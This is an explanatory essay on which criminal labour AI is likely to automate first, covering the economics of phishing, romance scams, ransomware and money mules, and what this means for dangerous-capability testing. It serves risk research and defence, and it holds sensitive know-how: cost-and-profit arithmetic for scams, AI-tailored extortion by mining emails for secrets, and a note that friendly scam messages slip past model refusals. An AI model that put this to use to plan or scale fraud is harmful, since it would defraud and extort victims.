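# Which criminal work AI automates first, and what that means for testing AI models

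## What is a criminal labour market, and what would it mean to automate it?

A criminal labour market is the set of arrangements through which people who organise crimes find, pay and keep the people who carry them out. Some of these workers earn something like a wage, some sell a service to any criminal who wants it, and some work under threat. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write messages, hold conversations and produce computer code can now do part of their work. These systems could first help with mass crime, in which criminals aim at large numbers of victims and put little effort into each, or with targeted crime, in which they put a lot of effort into one valuable victim, such as a particular company. A test for dangerous abilities that is built around break-ins at well-defended companies may miss a model's usefulness to fraudsters.

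*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes both attacks on computers and ordinary frauds that use the internet, and about a fifth of the total is spending on defence.

### Who does the work

In a common type of bank fraud, someone builds a fake bank website and someone sends the messages that lead people to it. A caller then phones the victim, poses as a bank employee and asks for a security code. The stolen money goes to a money mule, a person whose account the group uses to move it. A manager recruits the others and divides the takings. Other crimes need chat operators who keep up written conversations with victims, coders who write malicious software, or access sellers who break into company networks and sell access to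 them.

*Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) reviewed nineteen studies of how online fraud unfolds. The frauds shared three elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers and using money mules. The last two are staffing problems. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, also takes a team. A Dutch study in the review found groups of around 15 people, many of which outsource parts of the job. Scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers run online fraud, are larger, and traffickers supply much of their staff.

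### From lone experts to rented services

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this division of labour developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a tiny population of skilled people built their own tools and carried out a small number of very disruptive attacks. The web then brought in novices who used other people's tools without much idea of how they worked. Those tools were awkward to use, so a second market developed for help with running them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to rent out the tools and the help together. In this model, known as cybercrime-as-a-service, criminals sell or rent tools, access and labour to one another, so no single group needs every skill.

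Zeus, a program for stealing online-banking details, went through the whole change. It appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy, and each buyer had to tailor it to a particular bank. Then someone leaked the source code, which destroyed the market for copies, and people around Zeus began charging customers a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it fails, changed in a similar way. Small groups once launched them for political or personal reasons. Now customers with no technical skill can rent them from "booter" services, often to knock an opponent out of an online game.

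According to Doyle and Moschetta's *Tracking the unseen*, technically skilled criminals have spent more than a decade moving from carrying out attacks to supplying other criminals, which has let organised criminals with little expertise take their place. Years before chatbots, then, novices could already buy much of what AI seems to offer them, the means to carry out attacks that they lack the skill to carry out alone. Uplift, the increase in what an attacker can do or in the harm done because of AI, therefore has to be measured against what the same attacker could already rent.

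### Dull work and uneven pay

Renting out criminal services involves a lot of routine office work. The main study of this work is *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, published as a workshop paper in 2020 and later as a journal article. It draws on eleven interview sessions with people who ran booter services, and on searches of an archive of 25 criminal forums with more than 70 million posts. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance, which included renting and configuring servers, moving them when a hosting company dropped them, and answering customers whose payments had failed. Forum moderators read through hundreds of messages and abuse reports by hand. Many moderators worked unpaid or for around $20 a month, or made their money by promoting favoured sellers.

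People get bored with this work and quit. One participant in a chat channel wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it", referring to a network of hijacked devices. Burnout ends far more of these careers than the justice system does, according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the same research. The interviews covered only English-language booter services, and established organised crime groups may work quite differently.

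Collier and colleagues argue that such repetitive work had not already been automated because the groups lacked the skill. They could often buy the necessary technology but could not fit it into their own operations. Hughes and colleagues likewise count the automation of "boring" logistics (administration, customer management, turning stolen funds into usable money) among the key barriers to growth for many criminal businesses. An AI system that writes and repairs small programs on request could lower that barrier without inventing new attacks. Outsiders might easily overlook such a change. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, even when it is routine, because the people involved have incentives to describe it that way.

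Good pay figures for cybercrime are scarce, and the classic study of criminal pay is about drug selling. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) used detailed financial data from one street gang. On average, members earned somewhat more than they could have made legally, but the enormous risks of drug selling more than offset the difference. Pay was highly skewed towards the top, and the main economic motive was the prospect of future riches. One gang cannot represent all crime, and the lowest positions may pay better where legal work is worse or the trade is less hierarchical.

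Still, if the $20 moderator is at all typical, a boss saves almost nothing in wages by replacing the cheapest workers with software. The attraction would have to be that software does not quit and an operator can double its output without recruiting anyone. Wage savings look more plausible in more skilled jobs, such as managing servers for booter services, which struggle to find competent people willing to do it.

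### Tasks, workers and crime scripts

Breaking a crime into steps makes it easier to see what AI could take over. The criminologist Derek Cornish proposed a way to do this in his 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where the stock example is a restaurant visit: a customer enters, waits for a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves, hardly having to think about the sequence. A crime script describes an offence in the same way, with scenes, roles and props, and extends well beyond the moment of the crime. Cornish's example of professional car theft runs from the theft through concealment, disguise and marketing to disposal.

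The phishing script that Leclerc and Morgenthaler reproduce has ten stages. The criminals first form a group, obtain websites and other resources, and recruit money mules. They contact victims only at the fourth stage, then steal their details and the codes that unlock their accounts. Finally, they move the money, withdraw it, resell goods and spend the proceeds. The middle stages are mostly writing and talking, which AI does well. The first and last stages depend much more on cash, other people's bank accounts and trust between criminals.

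Automating a task is therefore different from replacing a worker. Suppose a group uses AI to write its phishing messages. The person who used to write them may move on to phoning victims. If the new messages also draw more replies, the group will need extra callers, and automation will have increased its demand for labour. AI replaces a worker only when the group can produce the same output with fewer people, which usually requires AI to do most of one person's tasks. AI may also do work that no one did before because it wasn't worth anyone's time.

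### Sorting crimes by gain and labour

We can compare crimes by how much money a criminal gains from each victim and how much labour each victim takes. The placings below are rough judgements based on how each crime works.

| Crime | Money gained per victim | Labour per victim | Where the labour goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising fraud (fake traffic that earns advertising money) | Very low | Very low | Building and maintaining bots |
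| Bulk phishing | Low to middling | Low | Calls to those who respond, then moving the money |
| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier to divert a payment) | High | Middling | Studying the firm, a few convincing messages |
| Romance-baiting (an emotional bond that leads to a fake investment) | High | High | Weeks of conversation |
| Ransomware against a company | Very high | Very high | Getting in, finding valuable data, negotiating |
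| Suburban burglary | Low to middling | High | Driving around, watching houses, carrying goods |

Romance-baiting and burglary both take many hours per victim, but romance-baiting is much easier to automate because its hours are spent on conversation. Burglary requires someone to go to the house and load a van, which a chatbot cannot do. Advertising fraud already takes so little labour per victim that AI can save hardly any, though it may still let one operator run more bots.

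Ransomware moves across this map, from mass crime to targeted crime. Its operators usually break in opportunistically, for example through bulk email, and only then research the company to find out what it earns. The victim can lose more than the criminal gains, because a company that pays a ransom may also lose weeks of production.

### What "first" can mean

The question of which crime AI automates first can be read in three ways, which can have different answers. The first is adoption, or where criminals start using AI. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had its main impact in areas that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud and social media bots, along with some romance scams. The second is replacement, or where criminal groups get by with fewer people. Usage figures cannot show this, but hiring might, and Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for labour-market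 changes in fraud operations. The third is added harm, or where losses rise furthest above what they would have been without AI. A fraudster who swaps an old script for an AI tool and steals no more than before is an early adopter but adds no harm.

Added harm can come about in several ways. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates from four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

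expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They distinguish volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a higher chance that each attack succeeds) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims). In an invented example, 100 groups each make 1,000 attempts a year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each success brings in $5,000, so victims lose $500,000 a year. Doubling the attempts and raising the success rate by half would triple the loss to $1.5 million. Keeping both at their original levels but attacking victims who lose $50,000 each would raise it to $5 million.

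Murray and colleagues studied nine attack scenarios and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario and language models took their place in the other eight, so the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Even if AI increases two kinds of crime by the same percentage, it adds more dollars of loss to the one with larger existing losses. Lukosiute and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year for cybercrime, so a 2% rise would add $10 billion a year.

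*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $50 billion of harm through high-volume crime and $18 billion through elite intrusion. These figures depend heavily on the model's inputs. For business email compromise and similar deception, the paper assumes that AI adds attempts equal to 15% of existing volume and that a fifth of these succeed. Although the estimate is modelled rather than measured, it is a reason to take mass crime seriously.

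A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help to someone trying to cause harm. Evaluators may set the model a task directly, such as finding a way into a practice computer system, or they may run a human uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is a human uplift study done for the research organisation RAND. Developers typically attach an if-then rule to the results, under which they add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. Murray and colleagues object that this approach measures capability, when it is risk that matters. A model's score on a difficult break-in helps estimate the chance that one attack succeeds, but not how many people would use the model for fraud, how many victims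 they would reach in a day, or how much money the safeguards would save.

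## Why did criminals have to choose between many victims and rich ones?

Fraudsters can send a million emails for very little money, but someone has to deal with every person who writes back. Until recently that had to be a human, who could hold only so many conversations in a day. Criminals could therefore rarely put much work into each of a large number of victims, so they had to choose between mass crime and targeted crime.

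### People who reply but never pay

The best-known account of this problem starts with the "Nigerian prince" email, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and later asks for fees to release it. On a website that collects these emails, 51% of them named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Nigeria seems like nearly the worst choice, because so many people associate it with this fraud. Scammers make up the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to live in Portugal.

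Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), argues that the bad story saves the scammer work. Sending the first email takes almost no time or money, but each reply starts a long exchange of emails and sometimes phone calls. Some of the people who reply eventually send money. Others grow suspicious halfway through or back out at the last step, and the scammer has then worked for nothing. A more believable email would bring in more replies and probably more people who pay, but most of the extra replies would come from people who back out, and the time spent on them would cancel the gain. The ridiculous story puts those people off before the scammer spends time on them.

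A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose a scammer corresponds with N people. A share d of them would pay, and each payer brings a net gain of G. Everyone else takes up labour worth C and yields nothing. Then

profit = N × [d × G − (1 − d) × C]

The scammer makes money when d × G is larger than (1 − d) × C. Collecting the terms in d on one side gives d × (G + C) > C, and so

d > C / (G + C)

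If 1% of people would pay, for example, each payer has to bring in more than 99 times what a wasted attempt costs for the crime to be profitable. In the email scam, that percentage is measured among the people who reply, since those who delete the message cost the scammer almost nothing.

Some invented figures illustrate how cheaper labour changes this condition. If a payer is worth $2,000 and a human operator costs $20 per correspondence, the scammer breaks even when about 1% of the people who reply go on to pay, or 100 out of 10,000. If software can hold the same conversation for $0.50, the scammer needs only about 0.025% to pay, or three people out of 10,000, and so has much less reason to scare off sceptics.

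### Choosing whom to pursue

Few criminals pursue everyone. They look for signs of a good prospect, such as an address in a wealthy area or a record of having fallen for a similar scam, and they make mistakes in both directions. They pass over some people who would have paid and waste time on others who never will. If t is the share of payers they pursue and f is the share of non-payers they pursue, the formula becomes

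profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

Setting t and f to 1 means pursuing everyone and gives back the first formula. Being pickier lowers f, but it also lowers t, because no sign perfectly separates payers from non-payers. The criminal does best by stopping where pursuing a few more people would add as much in wasted labour as in gains. When payers become rarer, the criminal has to be pickier, and so collects from a smaller fraction of a smaller group of payers.

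Herley works through a case in which the criminal can tell a random payer from a random non-payer 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable plan is to pursue 81.8% of them, along with 18.2% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the best plan is to pursue 34% of the payers and 1.3% of the rest. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold. The drop is steeper when payers are already very rare. If a success brings in 100 times what a failure costs, a fall from one payer in 100,000 people to one in a million cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 1,000. These multiples depend on assumptions about how well the criminal can pick people out, so they are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

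Variety among potential victims protects them in the same way. Suppose the people a criminal could exploit fall into 20 equal groups, each needing a different approach. Even though nobody takes extra precautions, the share who become victims in Herley's example drops from 34% to about 2%, because each group is too small to be worth the effort.

Small operators can also run out of money through bad luck. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $20, a criminal who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. If an attempt costs $0.50 and the success rate stays the same, that money buys 20,000 attempts, and the criminal is very unlikely to go broke before finding one. Cheap labour could therefore matter most to criminals without savings, who might otherwise have given up on a scheme that would have been profitable in the long run.

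All of this is theory, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may have survived for other reasons. Newcomers may copy friends and relatives who did well with it. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, so scammers benefit from trusted accomplices and local knowledge. It is even possible that most of the Nigerian emails come from beginners and fail, while a small number of more plausible ones earn most of the money.

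These objections don't affect the break-even condition, which only compares scammers' earnings with their costs. The claim that scammers tell a bad story on purpose is less certain, and a decline in absurd stories as scammers adopt AI wouldn't confirm it. Scammers who use the story as a filter should drop it once AI makes conversation easy, but those who merely copy one another might drop it too, because chatbots write plausible emails by default.

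Defenders can use the same arithmetic against scammers by adding people who will never pay. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates a scammer who bears a cost for every turn of conversation and sometimes meets a scambaiter, who poses as a victim to waste time and collect information. The scammer's average earnings fell steadily as scambaiters became more common, and turned negative when scambaiters made up somewhere above 55% of contacts. The threshold depends on the payoffs in the simulation. A scammer whose conversations cost pennies could stay profitable with more scambaiters than one who pays staff.

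### Why targeted attackers were at a disadvantage

An attacker who skips the mass email and studies each victim from the start has a different problem. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, breaks down an attacker's takings into three parts:

takings = people reached × share who fall for it × value taken from each

Mass attackers can reach far more people than attackers who work on each target individually. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If it also cost $2,800 to run, the same money would pay a minimum-wage attacker to spend an hour on each of 386 people, or about one person for every 900,000 emails the campaign sent.

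In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails worked on 16% of people and personalised ones on 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement does not make up for reaching 100,000 times fewer people. The spammer could not have afforded to personalise either, because at the campaign's rate of return, a 4.5-fold rise in success would have justified spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each email.

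That leaves the value taken from each victim. Targeted attackers need people who have far more to steal than the average person, and they need to know who those people are. Such people often exist, because wealth is so concentrated that only 1.8% of people in the US have more than the average. Identifying them is harder. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on a talk about the paper, explains that attackers often have little idea what a particular system contains, and that finding out also takes time. Even a rich person isn't a good target if the attacker can't get the money out.

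The cost of studying each victim gave everyone else some protection. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name might occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

### The claim that language models end the choice

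Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that large language models could let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (May 2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extended this argument from conversational scams to computer attacks in general. They wrote that attackers could seek breadth, with one attack that works on millions of people, or depth, with great effort against one valuable target such as a bank, but almost never managed both. Large language models could let them do both by giving each victim individual attention without a human doing the work.

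Their model of an attack's worth is deliberately simple:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

The last term is fixed, because understanding a program takes work whether a thousand people use it or a million. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software and treat all its users alike. There is some evidence that this fixed work holds criminals back. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, combined a mathematical model with two million attack signatures and argued that the initial expense of developing an attack makes criminals put off developing new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise treats human labour as the bottleneck, because there are more weaknesses than attackers can exploit.

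Carlini and colleagues suggest that AI could make it profitable to attack software with few users. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns the attacker $1 per user. Only programs with more than 10,000 users are worth attacking. If AI cuts the development cost to $100, a program with a few hundred users is worth attacking too. To try this out, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model from Anthropic, to look for security flaws in 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs that each had fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 cases, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The whole run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

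That was still too expensive to be profitable. For comparison, companies with millions of users were paying an average of $501 for reports of similar flaws. But the experiment is directly relevant to the protection that comes from variety. Twenty small groups of victims are hard to exploit when a person must prepare for each one separately, and much easier when a program can prepare for all of them.

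The other opportunity for criminals is tailored extortion. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim the same, and people with backups may see no reason to pay. An AI system could instead read everything on a computer and look for whatever its owner would pay most to keep private. The researchers tested this on the Enron emails, a long-public collection of about half a million messages to and from 150 employees of a failed energy company.

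The researchers first looked for passwords and card numbers. Conventional software for detecting sensitive data could process the whole email collection for $1.50. Cheap language models cost roughly $60 to $100, but found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms. The researchers then asked language models to work out the relationships between people from everything those people had written, which conventional software cannot do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. It was the only model they tried that could do so reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

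That is expensive compared with $1.50 for the older software, but the older software could not have found the affair. A person reading one email every ten seconds would need about 1,400 hours to get through the collection, so at $3,000 the model would cost less than any human reader paid more than about $2 an hour. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025, and based their argument on falling prices. They noted that one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost about a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

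The same reasoning suggests that ransomware gangs could turn to smaller companies. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model chose which files to attack, wrote the code and composed the ransom note, at a cost of about $0.70 per run. Suppose one small business in 1,000 would pay $5,000. Each attempt would then bring in $5 on average, which is too little for a gang with salaried staff but profitable if an attempt costs $0.70. However, the prototype started on a computer it had already infected, and the researchers did not model the break-in, the negotiation or the payment. If breaking in costs $10 per company, the attacker would lose money.

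### What must hold besides cheap text

Making it cheaper to give each victim individual attention narrows the gap between mass and targeted attacks, but only a very large fall in cost would close it. An attacker who spends $0.50 on each person, instead of an hour's wages, can reach 5,600 people for $2,800 rather than 386, but the spammer reached 62,500 times as many. AI may even be too expensive for bulk spam. The cheap models in the Enron test cost at least a hundredth of a cent to read each email, which is several times what the spammer could have afforded to add per email for a 4.5-fold improvement. Prices have room to fall further, but the earliest gains should come somewhere between bulk spam and attacks on the very rich, where a victim is worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and used to take too much time to target.

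Someone also has to check the AI's work. When a failed attempt costs nothing, errors do little harm to a criminal, as Carlini and colleagues argue, because if 10% of attempts fail, the takings fall by only 10%. In their browser experiment, though, 35 of the 54 reported flaws were false alarms, and the researchers had to check all 54 by hand because the model could not test them itself. If each check took an hour of a $50-an-hour specialist's time, the checking would cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. Worthless bug reports would take up the specialist's time just as people who never pay take up the Nigerian scammer's. This problem goes away only if AI can do the checking too, as the researchers expected it would.

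The software must also be about as persuasive as the person it replaces, up to the point where the victim pays. In the phishing trial in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written personalised emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, but getting someone to click is much easier than getting them to transfer money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether commercial models will run a delivery-fee scam on an online marketplace, points out that a model can appear to follow a scammer's instructions throughout a conversation and still get no money from the buyer. The scammer pays for the tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI, whether or not the scam succeeds.

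*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes how banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need money mules to turn reversible transfers into irreversible payments. Each mule can be used only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. The number of mules therefore limits theft, rather than the number of stolen passwords. Even if AI produced ten times as many willing victims, thieves would not have ten times as many mules to move the money.

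The earlier $2,000 example, in which all the figures are invented, can show how much these leftovers matter. In the third row, a person takes over from the AI for one reply in 20, at the old cost of $20. In the last row, there are also too few mules to handle the extra business, and half the money is lost.

| Who handles the replies | Cost per reply | Gain per payer | Share who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
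| A person | $20 | $2,000 | 0.99% |
| AI alone | $0.50 | $2,000 | 0.025% |
| AI, then a person for one reply in 20 | $1.50 | $2,000 | 0.075% |
| AI and a person, with too few mules | $1.50 | $1,000 | 0.15% |

Even in the last row, the scammer needs less than a sixth as many paying victims as a fully human operation does. But human labour now makes up two-thirds of the cost per reply. Making the AI free would lower that cost only from $1.50 to $1, so the larger possible saving is in the work of the person who steps in for one reply in 20. The table also assumes that the supply of victims stays the same, but if many scammers cut their costs at once, they will compete for the same people.

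Defences add another condition, at least for companies. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a target protected by n separate layers, each of which fails against a given attack with probability p. An attack gets through only if every layer fails, which has probability pⁿ. If each layer fails 43% of the time, adding ten layers means that attackers need about 4,600 times as many attempts for the same chance of success, so a modest amount of extra defence can cancel out a very large increase in cheap attacks.

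This holds only if the layers fail independently and attackers start over with each attempt. If attackers remember which layers they have beaten, the number of attempts they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender has to detect them during the attack. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 such attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt. The chance that any of them gets through is still below 5%. Few small targets have defenses like these. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found to the browser extensions' developers, one fixed the problem and the rest did not reply.

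The 2025 papers also describe models that are now well out of date. Carlini and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to help sophisticated groups much, because the models of the time could not match experts at finding or exploiting flaws in well-protected software. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, in about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. In *Failure got cheap*, a blogger writing as lucavauda argues that these figures are a reason to revise that view. When an attempt costs $20, attackers can afford thousands of failures even against hard targets, where the rewards are much larger. One company that buys such attacks offers up to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone.

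In the value equation, a lower fixed cost makes small targets worth attacking for the first time, but it also raises the profit on every large target that was already worth attacking. The equation alone therefore doesn't show which kind of crime gains more. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's own casework, found that criminals have so far used the cheaper tools mostly to move faster through familiar operations, with limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

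## Which criminal tasks should AI take over first, in theory?

A fall in the price of AI helps criminals with small and large targets alike, so we can't tell from the price alone which crimes will change first. Labour economics is more useful here because it studies the separate tasks within a job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines perform. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, which they call the displacement effect. Two other effects can raise demand for workers again. Cheaper production may let a business grow, so it needs more people for the tasks machines can't do. New tasks that people do better may also appear, which is the reinstatement effect. For example, a fraud group that gets more replies may need more callers, and it may also need someone to open new AI accounts whenever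 a provider closes the old ones.

### A rule for handing over a task

A group won't hand over a task just because AI can do it. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to whichever human or AI system costs least after allowing for risk. Adapted to a criminal group, AI takes over a task when

running the AI + checking its work + (extra errors × loss per error) < paying the worker

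Extra errors are the failures that AI adds compared with the worker. If the worker ruins 10 conversations in 100 and the AI ruins 15, the AI makes five extra errors.

Banerjee and colleagues list three kinds of risk from AI: unreliable output, breaches of regulations and damage to the organisation's reputation. A fraudster worries mainly about the first. An insurance company may end up in court if its chatbot gives customers false information, whereas a scammer uses a chatbot to deceive people. Criminals can therefore satisfy the rule more easily than legitimate businesses can, at least on tasks where an error does them little harm.

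Suppose a scam group pays one person to send first replies to strangers and another to make the final request for a large payment. The group is considering using one AI system for both jobs. In each job, the AI would lose five more of every 100 targets than the human does, a figure invented for this example.

| | First reply to a stranger | Final request for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worker | $0.50 | $20 |
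| Cost of running the AI | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Extra people lost by the AI | 5% | 5% |
| What each person is worth at this point | $4 | $10,000 |
| Average loss from extra errors | $0.20 | $500 |
| Total cost of using the AI | $0.21 | $500.50 |

A stranger who has just replied is worth $4 to the group on average, because one in 5,000 goes on to pay $20,000. Half of the victims who reach the final request pay that amount, so each is worth $10,000. Using AI saves the group 29 cents on each first reply but costs it an extra $480 on each final request.

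A group that looked only at wages would do the opposite. The person who makes the final request costs 40 times as much as the one who sends first replies, and looks like the obvious person to replace. But by that stage the victim is worth 2,500 times as much. Setting the two sides of the rule equal gives the share of extra errors that each task can bear:

- first reply: ($0.50 − $0.01) / $4 = about 12%
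- final request: ($20 − $0.50) / $10,000 = about 0.2%

Even if the worker who makes the final request cost $200, replacing that worker with AI would leave the group worse off once the AI lost more than two extra victims in 100.

Even if someone checks the AI's work, using the AI still costs more than using the worker. Suppose someone spends $5 worth of time reading each final request before it goes out, and catches four errors in five. The missed errors still cost an average of $100 per request. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the cost of having the worker redo whatever the check catches, which adds 80 cents here. The total is about $106, more than five times what the worker costs.

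The calculation reverses if the AI becomes better than the worker. An AI that kept one more victim in 100 than the worker did would bring in an extra $100 per request on average, and the group would switch to it even if the worker cost nothing. People may therefore keep doing high-stakes tasks for a long time before AI quickly takes them over.

Neighbouring tasks matter too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. When AI does a step, a person checks the result and tries again until it works, so the step costs

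time to prompt and check one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last one. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a human 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, so having a human do that step takes less time. Assigning each step separately to whoever does it best takes 35.4 units in total, while giving all three to AI, with one check at the end, takes 15.6.

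A phishing group might likewise give AI a whole run of written work, from sending the first message to picking out the promising replies, even if a person would do one of the steps better. The run would end where someone has to withdraw cash. The comparison is limited because the worker in the model can repeat a failed attempt. A scammer who loses one stranger can write to another, but can't repeat a botched final request to the same victim.

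### What moves a task up or down the order

Repetition makes a task more worthwhile to automate, because a group can spread the one-time cost of setting up an AI system over every use. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for tasks that involve interpreting images, individual firms could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the pay, and that this share would rise sharply if one supplier served the whole economy. Cybercrime-as-a-service could have the same effect, with one seller building an AI tool and renting it to hundreds of groups, so a small group wouldn't necessarily need to repeat a task often itself.

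AI should take over tasks that consist entirely of text or speech before tasks that need a body. It should also take over a task sooner if the criminal loses little when an attempt fails, as with the first replies, or if feedback comes quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking becomes more expensive the longer the truth takes to come out, which can be milliseconds for an error in computer code and years for an investment in a start-up. A phisher can see within a day how many people clicked, but someone running a romance scam may not find out for weeks that the chatbot has been putting people off.

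How much work it takes to check a result, compared with producing it, also matters. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated companies, an AI tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews everything it produces, as long as reviewing takes much less work than producing. It doesn't pay for itself when reviewing takes nearly as much work as making the decision. A criminal can check a stolen password by trying to log in, but checking an AI's estimate of how large a ransom a company could afford means repeating much of the research.

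If a task needs scarce, well-paid skills, the right-hand side of the rule is higher and the task moves up the order. A group that can't find a specialist at any price would have to give up on the crime without AI, so it will accept quite poor AI.

Replacing accomplices with AI can lower a criminal's risk of being caught in some ways and raise it in others. Every accomplice could be arrested or inform on the others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that investigators also identify attackers partly from human habits, such as how they design their attacks and which malicious programs they reuse. Using AI instead of people removes some of this evidence, but a commercial AI provider may keep records of what its customers ask for. Bosses would probably most like to automate the riskiest jobs, such as collecting money in person, but a chatbot can't do them.

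AI should take over a task later if models refuse to help with it, because a criminal group then has to spend time getting around the refusal or use a less capable model that doesn't refuse. Refusals should delay some tasks more than others, since a model can more easily recognise harm in a request to break into a named company than in a request for a friendly message to a stranger, which looks like any other friendly message. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that such safeguards have limited the growth of new harms on criminal forums.

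### Very cheap workers and simple scripts

Suppose a trafficker forces someone to send the first replies, so each reply costs 5 cents instead of 50. The AI, at 21 cents, is no longer worth using. To compete, it could lose at most one extra stranger in 100, down from 12 when replies cost 50 cents. Trafficked workers may therefore undercut software that would easily replace someone on a salary.

The delay may last longer than this comparison suggests. Once a boss has set up a guarded site and paid traffickers for workers, most of the money is spent, however much those workers do. AI then has to cost less than the little the boss spends on an extra hour of their work, at least until the boss needs to recruit again or move the site. AI could even make captive workers more profitable, for example by translating their messages to victims whose language they don't speak. But captives try to escape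 and may talk to the police, so they cost the boss more than just food and guards.

AI can also save little on tasks that simple scripts already do, because those tasks make up a small share of a crime's costs. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* estimates economy-wide gains by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. The same arithmetic works for a single crime. If writing and sending emails makes up 2% of a phishing group's costs, AI that did both for free would save 2%. If answering replies makes up 60% and AI halves that cost, it would save 30%.

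The first case probably better describes bulk sending, which was already very cheap. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that low-skilled criminals gained little from AI coding tools compared with the pre-made scripts they already had.

This arithmetic covers only crimes that people already commit. If a crime was too expensive for anyone to attempt, there is no worker to compare the AI with, so the AI's full cost only has to be lower than the expected takings. Crimes that become profitable this way create new victims, which making existing crimes cheaper doesn't do by itself.

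### Mass crime first

The argument for AI taking over mass crime first is that mass crime tolerates errors. An operator can send thousands of AI-written messages without reading them, keep the versions that get replies and drop the rest. Each target is worth little, feedback arrives quickly and the work is all text, so the operator can start with mediocre AI and improve it along the way.

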